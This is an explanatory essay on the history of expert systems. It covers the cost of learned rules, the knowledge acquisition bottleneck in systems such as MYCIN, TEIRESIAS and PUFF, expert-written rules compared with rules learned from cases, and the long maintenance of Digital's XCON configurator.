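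They argue that learned control rules overfit too, because rules that suited the training problems may send the program down useless paths on others. To test this, they kept every control rule and preferred whichever had come up most often. They measured the program's work by counting comparisons between goals and rules, which doesn't depend on the computer's speed. For a small sentence-parsing program with 14 initial rules, the average number of comparisons was lowest after four training problems, then rose steadily up to the eighteenth. In an artificial domain with 45 rules, it was lowest after three.

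The exception was a set of block-stacking problems that were all essentially the same. The program learned what it needed from the first one, and the amount of computation per problem stayed level afterwards. When some problems involved taller towers, the computation rose again, because rules learned from the harder problems interfered with those that worked for the easier ones. Holder and Chaudhry therefore suggest stopping the learning early. But they had no theory to predict when to stop, so they needed a separate set of test problems to find the point where computation was lowest.

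The two kinds of learner have similar curves but fail in different ways. A slow control rule delays an answer that the program might still get right, whereas an overfitted classifier gives wrong answers. Making matching faster would not correct the classifier's errors.

### What depended on the matcher

A single chunk could be slow to match because of Soar's language and the requirement to find every match. The number of partial matches can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, so faster hardware could only postpone the problem, but changing the language removed it. Tambe and colleagues found that large numbers of chunks still slowed Soar down, even when each one was quick to match. In the grid task, 142 such chunks roughly doubled the time per action. The researchers thought parallel processors might be able to absorb this kind of growth.

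Later evidence on large sets of learned rules was mixed. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied Dispatcher-Soar, a system that worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 over 200 problems. To their surprise, the matching effort per decision did not rise. The total time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 learned rules, for reasons they could not identify. The system also needed fewer decisions as it learned, and rules learned later were still useful, though less so than early ones.

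*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) examined several large systems, including one that learned 113,938 rules. It found that the standard matching algorithms, Rete and Treat, scaled poorly, partly because each new fact affected more rules as the collection grew. An improved version of Rete later removed the main causes of the slowdown, which suggests that much of the extra matching time per rule came from the algorithm.

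Whatever matcher a system uses, an added rule takes time at every decision where the system has to consider it, but helps only where it applies. Good organisation can reduce the number of such decisions. Soar, for instance, could rule out a chunk from an unrelated part of a task after one comparison. Further training does not slow a neural network of fixed size in this way, because the network performs the same calculations with different weights. An instruction file is closer to a rule base, since a language model processes every line before each task.

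Minton's formula needs some adjustment before it can apply to human corrections. It measures only time because EBL's rules mostly give answers that the program could already have reached. A person usually corrects a model because its answer is wrong, so the formula should also weigh the errors a correction prevents against any it causes elsewhere. A correction that slows every answer slightly may well be worth keeping if it prevents a serious mistake once a year.

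## Why was it hard to get experts' reasons into a machine?

Explanation-based learning started from a domain theory that someone had already written. The builders of expert systems had to produce that kind of knowledge from scratch, usually by questioning a specialist. Many of them came to believe this was the slowest and most expensive step in the project, a claim known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

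### Where the idea came from

A Stanford group ran into this problem in the 1960s while building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the group, gives an example from the earliest version, in which the atomic weight of carbon was part of the program code. A chemist who needed a new element had to wait for a programmer to rewrite a function. Moving such facts into separate tables made them easy to edit but didn't help the programmers find out what else the chemists knew.

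Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called acquiring knowledge from experts the "bottleneck problem". He thought that a program's power came more from specialist knowledge than from its method of inference, so a shortage of knowledge limited what the program could do. Much of this knowledge was good guesses and habits of practice that no textbook recorded. Experts couldn't simply recite it either, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum proposed that a second person, the knowledge engineer, draw the knowledge out by taking the expert through many specific problems.

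His group also tried to get rules without relying on experts to explain them. Its program Meta-DENDRAL worked out rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, using measurements of molecules with known structures. In some tests it recreated rules that the chemists had already supplied. For a family of molecules whose rules chemists had not fully worked out, it found rules that experts judged excellent.

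### The knowledge engineer's routine

One of the quicker projects was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. The engineers reused MYCIN's inference engine without its rules about infections, and worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist to write 55 new rules. They ran more cases as they added rules, and the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when a wrong diagnosis followed logically from what he had told them. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the human diagnosis about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity ratings had to match.

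MYCIN's builders followed a similar cycle. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and reran old cases. If an old case now came out wrong, the two discussed it and started again. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until one failed. They stopped when a substantial number of cases produced no problems.

The group had hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules first. They had the most trouble with the certainty factor, because they found it hard to put a number on a single rule and easier to judge that one piece of evidence was stronger than another. Experts also sometimes had to learn how the program would use a rule before they could predict its effect. Both findings count against van Melle's view that people could safely change rules one at a time.

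Published costs are scarce. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time, or under an hour and under two days per rule, respectively. In Project Halo, three teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer examination questions. *Project Halo* (Friedland et al., 2004) puts the cost at roughly $10,000 a page. For Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge, *How Much Is a Triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates $5.71 per statement, based on an estimated total of $120 million for 21 million statements.

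These figures are hard to compare because a Cyc statement can be a single simple fact, a textbook page contains many facts and rules, and PUFF's engineers began with a working inference engine. The figures also don't show how much each rule or statement contributed to accuracy. We can safely conclude only that the cost depended heavily on how narrow the subject was and how much reasoning each entry had to support.

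### TEIRESIAS: correcting a program through its explanation

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, so that a physician could find and repair a faulty line of reasoning without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a full session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's blood infection was probably due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two bacteria that MYCIN had missed.

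TEIRESIAS had a record of every rule MYCIN had tried, and used it to display RULE184, the rule behind the wrong answer. Under this rule, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its broader category is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said its last condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have placed the organism in the family Enterobacteriaceae.

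The program then showed two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marked the condition that had blocked each one. The expert replied that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule therefore had to be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would put this organism in that family.

The expert typed a rule in English: if the patient had a primary infection of the bloodstream and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was evidence of strength 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS, which relied mostly on keywords, misread the two conditions as four, and the expert corrected them in an editor. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with existing rules about categories. Those that mentioned the infection and the site usually also mentioned where the bacteria had entered the body, so the program proposed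 a third condition, entry through the gut, which it took from this patient's record. The expert accepted it.

Before saving the rule, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for the reason for adding it. Davis included this step because MYCIN's experts had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense. The program stored the answer with the author's name, the date and the patient's case, then reran the consultation, and all three errors were gone. MYCIN had now identified the organism's family, so RULE184 no longer applied, and another existing rule used the family to suggest the two missing bacteria.

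Davis thought experts found it much easier to explain what the program had missed in a particular case than to answer a general question about what it should know. The session makes this plausible, because by the end the expert had to supply only one rule, with a known conclusion, that would apply to a patient whose details were already on the screen.

Focusing on one patient also risked making the rule too specific. Davis acknowledged that the condition about the gut was only a plausible guess, and that the right condition might be more general. Explanation-based learning could make a similar mistake, as when it kept the telephone in its concept of kidnapping. The stored reason recorded only that MYCIN had failed to work out the category and had therefore misapplied RULE184. Someone reading it later would learn why the new rule had seemed necessary, but not why its conditions point to Enterobacteriaceae.

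TEIRESIAS is probably the closest ancestor of explanatory interactive learning for neural networks. It explained an answer by displaying the rules that had produced it, so editing one of those rules changed the reasoning directly, but correcting a neural network's attributions can leave its answers almost unchanged.

The session is a demonstration rather than a trial. Davis created the error by deleting a rule from MYCIN, which guaranteed that one new rule could fix it, and the program recorded Davis as the new rule's author. He considered the method best suited to the later stages of a project, when only a few rules are missing, and he had barely addressed how a new rule might affect the others. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that the infectious disease specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used the complete program, but it counts the experiment a success and notes that much of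 the code went into a later toolkit.

### Experts' rules against rules learned from cases

If experts can recognise the right answer more easily than they can explain it, a program might do better by learning from their decisions. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, tested this on soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A learning program produced the other set from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give the results for 340 cases:

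| Result | Pathologists' rules | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease. They were less reliable at ranking it above the alternatives, and the ranking depended partly on arithmetic the researchers had chosen.

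Their rule for powdery mildew, for example, has three significant conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Its two confirmatory conditions are low rainfall and a normal or above-normal temperature. The system averages each group, then weights the significant conditions at 80% and the confirmatory ones at 20%. A plant that meets every condition except low rainfall scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant meets six of the seven significant conditions for downy mildew, so it scores 0.79 for that disease even though downy mildew grows on the underside of the leaf. The system suggests both diseases.

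A pathologist might consider the location of the mildew decisive, but this scheme gives it no more weight than any other significant condition. The researchers had simply assumed the 80:20 split. Some of the gap between 71.8% and 97.6% may therefore come from how they combined the pathologists' reasons rather than from the reasons themselves.

The comparison was also less clean than it looks in the table. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program used prior knowledge that experts had provided. Marion Edwards later tried to reproduce the results with a public version of the data and could not. Her note, which Bloedorn (1992) circulated in *Soybean data explanation*, reports that the public file differed from the original and contained contradictions, such as 144 plants recorded as having normal stems but also as having fallen over.

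She also found problems in two of the experts' rules. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten public cases of the disease. Either the rule or the data might have been wrong. With corrected data and one of several scoring methods, the experts' rules identified an average of 83% of cases per disease. This is a reason not to treat the exact figures as settled, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the data were different.

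In a separate test, Ben-David and Mandel used learning programs with no built-in expert knowledge. Students graded up to 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based on four qualities, including teaching method and attitude to students. They then wrote rules to reproduce their grades. Fourteen students completed both parts to their own satisfaction. The researchers trained several models on 70% of each student's grades and compared them with that student's rules on the remaining 30%.

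The average squared error was 1.27 for the students' rules, 0.55 for a symbolic learning program, 0.53 for ordinary regression and 0.32 for a neural network. The network was more accurate than the rules for all 14 students. Judging from the spread of the grades, always guessing the average would have given an error of about 1, so the students' rules seem to have done worse than that, even though the students were describing their own judgements.

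We shouldn't generalise too far from this result, because the students were not experts, had no real stake in the task, and never got to revise their rules after seeing them fail. An expert system's rules normally went through many rounds of revision, so the result is better evidence about first drafts than about finished systems.

### Did it matter how engineers asked?

Engineers had several ways to question an expert, and researchers began to compare them in the 1980s. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) tested four of them on classification tasks in two subjects, with eight experts in each subject. One was a structured interview. In protocol analysis, an expert solves a problem while thinking aloud, and an engineer turns the transcript into rules. In a card sort, the expert groups cards that name the items and explains the groups.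 A laddered grid uses repeated prompts to build a hierarchy of more general and more specific terms. Engineers commonly used protocol analysis, but it was the least efficient of the four.

This is slightly surprising because thinking aloud seems closer to actual reasoning than sorting cards does. But a transcript leaves the engineer much to interpret. In their study of industrial lighting experts, *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) allowed for this by having two engineers independently extract rules from the same transcripts.

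Burton and colleagues also ran the procedure on people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer therefore can't tell whether rules contain real expertise by how reasonable they sound. The only reliable check is to run them on cases with known answers.

A study of 16 experts was large for this field. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) explain that more than about 20 experts are difficult to assemble and expensive to test, and that experts in the same subject differ in ability and in how they think. An apparent difference between two techniques may therefore come from the people who tried them. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods then in use, concluded that none was best in every situation. It also criticised system builders for overvaluing textbooks and experts' own claims about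 how they solve problems.

### Why experts' accounts fell short

A common explanation is that experts have limited access to their own reasoning. *Eliciting Expertise* describes skills so routine that experts "no longer know what they do or why". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the best-known evidence that people in general have this limit. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

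Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about what causes what, and that an outside observer would give much the same explanation. This fits the finding that people with no knowledge of a subject could write plausible rules about it. It also fits the lecturer study, where models learned more from the students' grades than the students managed to put into rules.

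Compton and Jansen (1990) argued in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* that an expert who gives a reason is justifying a conclusion, not reporting how he or she reached it. A good justification depends on the context, especially on which other conclusions someone might find plausible. A physician will mention different findings to rule out one disease than to rule out another. The reason may be sound in that conversation but too broad as a permanent rule.

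MYCIN's history partly supports this account. The experts found it easier to rank pieces of evidence than to give each one an absolute strength. In the TEIRESIAS session, two conditions seemed sufficient until the program suggested a third. On this view, asking experts to introspect harder won't help much, and showing them a specific mistake and recording the context along with the reason works better. Compton's group later did this with a method called ripple-down rules.

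Sociologists and anthropologists put more of the blame on the engineers. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing AI laboratories, argued in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that knowledge engineers treated knowledge as something explicit in one person's head. They therefore relied on interviews and paid little attention to how people worked, including what they learned from colleagues. "Extracting" knowledge this way was bound to seem slow, because the interviews left out part of what the engineers wanted.

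Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he later argued that expert systems work partly because their users supply skills that the programs lack. For example, the soybean system depends on a grower who can recognise whether the leaves are abnormal and whether rainfall has been normal.

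All of these explanations could contribute to the soybean result. The pathologists may not have known how much weight they gave to each symptom. Their descriptions may have assumed a contrast with particular diseases, and the researchers chose the formula that combined the conditions. The studies show that people's stated rules can perform much worse than their decisions, but not how much of the loss came from the expert's account and how much from the engineer's translation.

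### Was acquisition really the main obstacle?

Cullen and Bryman (1988), in *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck: Time for Reassessment?*, questioned whether knowledge acquisition was the main obstacle to building expert systems. A journal editorial from the same period, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, called the bottleneck an "early slogan" that had motivated "an army of research workers", and said it was unclear whether industry was using their results. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the expectations surrounding the field with actual projects, and much of their advice was about choosing suitable applications. A project could fail because its problem was badly chosen, even if its engineers interviewed experts well.

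MYCIN's builders provide some evidence for the sceptics. They believed the cycle of writing and testing rules was one of the key problems, but they spent much of their time, particularly in the early years, changing the program so it could handle new kinds of knowledge efficiently, or at all. PUFF's engineers could reuse that program, which is probably one reason they finished so quickly.

The answer also depends on what counts as acquisition. PUFF took at most 20 person-weeks of engineering, or 800 hours at 40 hours a week, and at most 50 hours of the specialist's time. If the real totals were close to these limits, talking to the specialist was a small part of the work, and most of the effort went into turning what he said into rules that worked together.

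## What did it take to keep XCON correct?

XCON grew to have more than a hundred times as many rules as the engineers wrote for PUFF, and Digital Equipment Corporation's factories depended on it, so it is a good case for studying what happens to experts' rules after the first version works.

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A VAX-11/780, the first model XCON handled, typically had about 90 parts, chosen from a catalogue of about 420. Staff called technical editors checked by hand that the parts would work together, added any that the customer had forgotten, and decided where each one went. Their work had become a bottleneck, and Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on an expert system instead, which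 he called R1 in his papers and Digital called XCON.

### A rule and its exception

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translates several of the program's production rules into English. Two of them install power supplies. In simplified form:

| | General rule | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current subtask | Assigning a power supply | Assigning a power supply |
| Already in the cabinet | A module of any type | A unibus adaptor |
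| Space for a supply | Yes | Yes |
| Parts available | A power supply | A power supply and an H7101 regulator |
| Action | Install the supply | Install the supply and the regulator |

A unibus adaptor connects the computer to devices such as printers and terminals. If the cabinet contains one and a regulator is available, both rules match. McDermott wrote R1 in a language called OPS4, whose interpreter picks a rule that has all of another rule's conditions plus at least one more. The special rule therefore fires first and uses up the space, so the general rule no longer applies. If the order has no regulator, a third rule adds one.

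The same preference determined when R1 left a subtask. McDermott had divided the configuration work into 84 subtasks with about eight rules each. One rule in each subtask had only one condition, that the subtask was the current one, and its action was to leave. Every other rule in the subtask was more specific, so this one fired only when no other rule applied, and nobody had to specify that order separately.

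### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott spent five or six days learning the task from Digital's staff, studied two manuals, and had a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979. It could configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September the system had about 750 rules, so the prototype had contained only a third of them. McDermott remarks in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, that special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

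The experts could describe the subtasks and the usual action in each, but they were poor at listing exceptions on request. When McDermott pressed them for anything he had missed, they usually assured him that he had it all. Then they saw R1's output and asked how it could have done that. Most of the missing conditions seemed obvious once somebody explained them. This fits Davis's reason for having TEIRESIAS start from a specific mistake.

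Many of the exceptions also came up rarely. When McDermott tracked 20 orders, he found that R1 used about a third of its rules on every order and another third on none of them. (He left out the rules that only printed the results.)

The rule counts up to December 1980 come from McDermott's history. The next two come from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, a member of one of Digital's AI groups, and the last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

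| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in OPS5, a newer version of the language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and missing rules added |
| Around 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's staff take over upkeep |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines |
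| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

During 1980, R1 also slowed from an average of 2.5 minutes of computing time per order to about 15. McDermott attributes the slowdown to more complex orders, the second run that some orders now needed, and Digital's move of the program to a slower computer, so most of it was not due to the utility problem.

### Fifty test orders and eight months of real ones

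In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faulty knowledge after each batch of ten orders, and R1 then correctly configured the orders it had got wrong. The experts were very impressed, and Digital began to use R1 regularly in January 1980.

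At first R1 seemed to do even better. By April it had configured over 300 more orders, and experts had rejected only nine of the results. But from May to the end of the year, the people supervising it in Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected R1 to get at least 90% right by then.

An engineer examined each report to find the cause. The reports divided fairly evenly among five:

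- The database described a component incorrectly.
- A rule was wrong.
- R1 lacked a rule that it needed.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.
- Nothing was wrong, and the person reporting the problem was confused.

Each cause therefore accounted for problems with roughly 8% of orders. Excluding input errors and false alarms, R1's own knowledge was at fault in about 24% of orders. The rate was similar in the formal test, where R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, or 24% if no order had more than one. It also roughly matches McDermott's 1979 promise of a program that would configure at least 75% of orders correctly. On this reading, R1 hadn't got worse since the test, but people had come to expect more of it.

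The nine failures in 300 orders are harder to reconcile with the later reports. In the spring of 1980, the rewritten program became available, orders became more complex, and more plants began to use R1, any of which could have raised the error rate. The plants also got a standard form for reporting problems, which probably prompted complaints that people would not have made before.

McDermott's explanation is that R1 was still inexperienced, having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A test of 50 orders could not have shown much about how it handled rare situations. If a particular combination of parts turns up in one order in 200, a random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including it (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). A program that needs hundreds of rules for such combinations can pass the test while many of those rules are still wrong or missing.

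About two in five reports were false alarms or input errors, which gave no grounds for changing R1's knowledge. If the maintainers had written a new rule for every complaint, much of their work would have gone into correcting knowledge that was already right. Digital avoided this by having someone diagnose each report before anyone changed the rules, so even a mistaken complaint took up an engineer's time.

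### Why "quite easy" became difficult

In April 1980 McDermott wrote that refining and extending a system like R1 was "quite easy". Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

Good evidence supported the early claim. When an expert objected to one of R1's actions, McDermott could usually find the responsible rule quickly, because he knew which subtask R1 had been working on. He then asked what the expert would have done and how the expert would have known to do it. He often fixed the problem by copying the rule and adding a condition to the copy. If R1 had no information about the new condition, he also had to write rules to collect it. Harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask.

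But this was one person's experience repairing rules he had written himself, in a program less than 18 months old. The method also left many nearly identical rules. If several rules share five conditions and one of those conditions is wrong, someone has to find and edit every rule that contains it.

The rewrite of early 1980 shows how much of this had built up after only a year. Four people at Carnegie Mellon spent about four person-months on it. Their new version did slightly more than the old one with 500 rules instead of 750. They dropped about 100 rules that checked whether R1 had finished a subtask, because the checks had proved unnecessary, and about 50 that the new language made redundant. They added 25 for new abilities and 25 to replace two pieces of ordinary program code. McDermott had written that code because the experts swore, wrongly, that they had told him everything about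 the two subtasks. Removing duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the strategy eliminated about 150 more rules, a fifth of the original program.

McDermott was surprised by the size of the saving and by how long the work took. He concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, because experts reveal what they know only when they see mistakes. He also concluded that this makes the rules convoluted and harder for people to understand, and he expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

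The second difficulty is that the order in which rules fire isn't written down anywhere. It depends on the rules' conditions, so correcting one rule can affect whether another fires. Suppose Digital introduces a cabinet in which every power supply needs a bracket. A maintainer copies the general rule for power supplies and adds the conditions that the cabinet is the new type and that a bracket is available. The new rule is correct, and so is the old special rule about regulators. But if the new cabinet contains a unibus adaptor, both rules match. Each has a condition that the other lacks, so the preference for special cases can't decide between them, and the language falls back on general tie-breakers that have nothing to do with power supplies. Whichever rule fires first fills the space, and the computer ends up missing either the bracket or the regulator.

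The maintainer can repair this with a rule for adaptors in new cabinets. With three independent exceptions instead of two, the program might need up to four such combination rules. The number of possible conflicts rises faster than the number of rules. A subtask with eight rules has 28 pairs of rules, and one with 16 has 120. Someone has to know which pairs can conflict, although most never will.

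Others who worked on rule-based systems described similar problems. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* describes rules that fire when they shouldn't, rules that fire in the wrong order, and changes that are awkward to make, and attributes all three to how such programs control the sequence of rules. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, add that a rule's function is usually poorly specified, which makes the rule hard to understand and modify. A course text from the University of Auckland includes a rule from a later version of XCON that helps decide whether a disk drive can go in a cabinet. The rule's first condition only limits it to one stage of the process and has nothing to do with disk drives. The text has to explain this in a comment beside the condition, because the rule looks like a plain list of facts to check.

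The experts' reasons had mostly disappeared by this point as well. When an expert explained to McDermott why a condition had to hold, only the condition went into the rule. R1 also stored its subtasks only as names, with no description of what each one was for. McDermott could remember the conversations, but an engineer who joined Digital in 1984 would have had to work out the reasons from the rules or find someone who knew them.

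### Twelve people, then a new language

Digital set up a group of 12 people in 1980 to take over R1. Only five of them maintained and extended the rules. One managed the group, three collected data on components, and three worked on how R1 fitted into the company, including the forms for reporting problems.

McDermott says the maintainers took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5 and could then make appropriate changes. Polit says most of the group were engineers with no background in AI, and that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over upkeep. The two accounts are compatible if learning to edit a rule was much quicker than learning to take responsibility for the whole program.

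Digital later created a formal training programme to avoid the same trouble with other systems. Preparing a new maintainer took about a year, with a 14-week course followed by nine months as an apprentice on an expert system. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second system, XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components, so the company had to train other people for that. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

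The rate of change in 1987 makes this easy to believe. Changing half of 6,200 rules in a year means changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. The number of edits may have been higher, since a rule changed three times would count only once. The work would have occupied about six people full time if each change took half a day to make and test, and about 25 if each took two days.

Digital responded by developing a new rule-based language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and starting to rewrite XCON in it. In RIME, programmers sort rules by their role in a decision, such as proposing a step, rejecting a proposal or choosing between the remaining proposals. A maintainer could then write a separate rule for choosing between two ways of installing a power supply, instead of relying on one rule having more conditions than the other. This addresses hidden ordering more directly than the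 1980 rewrite did, but it would not reduce the number of new products that XCON had to handle.

### New products or old mistakes?

Some of the changes counted in the 50% figure were certainly repairs, but others were needed because the company constantly changed what it sold, so the figure is not an error rate. Polit says that the maintainers continually updated XCON for new options.

The best breakdown covers June to December 1980, when the program grew by about 350 rules. Problem reports had revealed missing knowledge, which accounted for about 100 of them. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities:

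| Reason for adding rules | Rules (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that problem reports showed was missing | 100 |
| Configuring incomplete orders without the missing parts | 50 |
| Following special requirements from particular customers | 100 |
| Planning the layout of the customer's room | 100 |

None of the last three was a response to a faulty rule. For example, R1 added any parts that a customer had forgotten, as McDermott had designed it to. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made it less useful. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could while someone contacted the customer, so R1's diagrams showed a computer that the plant was not going to build. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital therefore made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out the parts that could not work without the missing ones.

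The request for customers' special requirements came from the same plant. The room layouts became worthwhile because Digital planned to move R1 into its sales offices, where staff would know the dimensions of the customer's room. All three changes followed from new uses for the program rather than new products. Adding new products also took work. In October 1980, two members of Digital's group extended R1 to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. Many of the old rules applied to it, but it also had different constraints.

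By this count, about 70% of the growth came from new demands and 30% from gaps in R1's knowledge. These proportions are rough and probably understate the repairs, because they include added rules but not corrections to existing ones. The categories also overlap, because a missing rule produces the same kind of problem report whether an expert forgot to mention it in 1979 or the component it concerns went on sale last month.

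There is no comparable breakdown for 1987, but we can estimate how many of the changes were new rules. XCON gained about 3,700 rules in the three or four years after Polit's count of 2,500, or roughly 900 to 1,200 a year. If the 3,100 annual changes include new rules, about 30% to 40% of them were additions and the rest were changes to existing rules. We don't know how many of the changes to existing rules corrected an error and how many followed a new product.

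Any system that configured Digital's computers, including a neural network, would have needed new knowledge to handle a new disk drive. But the time it took to add that knowledge to XCON safely depended on how its rules were organised. The number of changes is therefore weak evidence against production rules, but the growing difficulty of making each one is much stronger evidence.

### Was it worth the upkeep?

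XCON seems to have been worth maintaining for Digital. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95% to 98% accurate, and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million. It is unclear whether either figure is net of maintenance costs, but even 100 maintainers at an assumed $100,000 a year each would have cost $10 million, less than half of either estimate.

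An accuracy of 95% to 98% still means 20 to 50 faulty configurations in every 1,000 orders. In 1981, McDermott had suspected that many of R1's supporters at Digital thought it would one day be finished. He thought it would always make mistakes, as human experts do, and wondered whether a large company would be emotionally prepared to rely on a system it knew to be fallible.

Digital relied on XCON and built more systems around it. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) reviews a decade of work on what had become a core group of configuration systems. It is unclear when or why Digital stopped using XCON, so we can't say that the burden of upkeep was the reason. In 1987, when half of XCON's rules were changing every year, Digital still considered the program valuable enough to rewrite.

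## Was XCON typical, and did better-organised knowledge cost less to maintain?

XCON was unusually large, and Digital thought it worth maintaining even though half its rules changed every year and the company had to start rewriting it. Its history therefore doesn't show that most expert systems failed because their rules became too hard to maintain, as a common account says. Testing that account would require evidence about the systems that companies stopped using.

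### What happened to the first commercial systems

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used the telephone to trace an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue and collected each one's history. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were thriving.

Gill found that many of the systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they performed poorly or failed to pay for themselves. Some users never accepted the system, some companies could not keep its developers or mishandled the move from development to maintenance, and others changed their priorities.

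This counts against the idea that rules usually decayed until their answers were no good. It doesn't rule out maintenance as a cause, because losing the developers and botching the handover are both maintenance problems. Digital needed about a year to train each new maintainer, and it had a whole group to do it. A company with only one or two people who understood the rules could lose the ability to change them if one person resigned. The damage would have depended partly on how easily a newcomer could read the rules, which is a technical matter.

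The survival rate is also hard to interpret. A catalogue of commercial applications probably leaves out many systems that failed early, so the true rate may be lower than a third. We would also need the survival rate of ordinary business software from the same years to know whether a third is low. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) gives three to five years as the typical lifetime of a system that nobody maintains. If that is right, many systems that lost their developers around 1987 would have been out of use by 1992 even if their rules had been perfect at the start.

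Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, provide more detail on eight systems that they helped to build at Nokia between 1986 and 1990. Part of one system, a design aid for radio circuits, clearly failed because of maintenance. The team wanted to fill it with experienced engineers' design rules. A prototype was fairly easy to make, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and the graphical interface lasted longer than the rules did.

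DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, was the system in the group most like XCON. Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries and retired it in about 1997, when fixed exchanges became a less important business. MATIAS, which analysed farm loan applications for a Finnish bank, had a few thousand IF-THEN rules that were difficult to check and maintain, but the bank still used it in production.

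Nurminen and colleagues reject the advice that expert systems need a stable environment, because none of their eight systems had one. They found IF-THEN rules harder to maintain than most other ways of storing knowledge. They also found that a system needed fewer changes if it left some decisions to an expert user, who could handle new requirements without anyone modifying the program. These are the builders' own judgements about their most influential systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often expert systems survived. They do show that a system could survive changes in its subject.

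### A configurator that stated facts instead of steps

AT&T had much the same problem as Digital. Its telephone equipment came with many options, and staff copied the ordering rules from engineering drawings into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which then went out of date. In 1990 a team of seven built PROSE, a system that produced price quotes and factory orders and checked configurations that customers had worked out. The first version was ready eight months after the team first met with its users.

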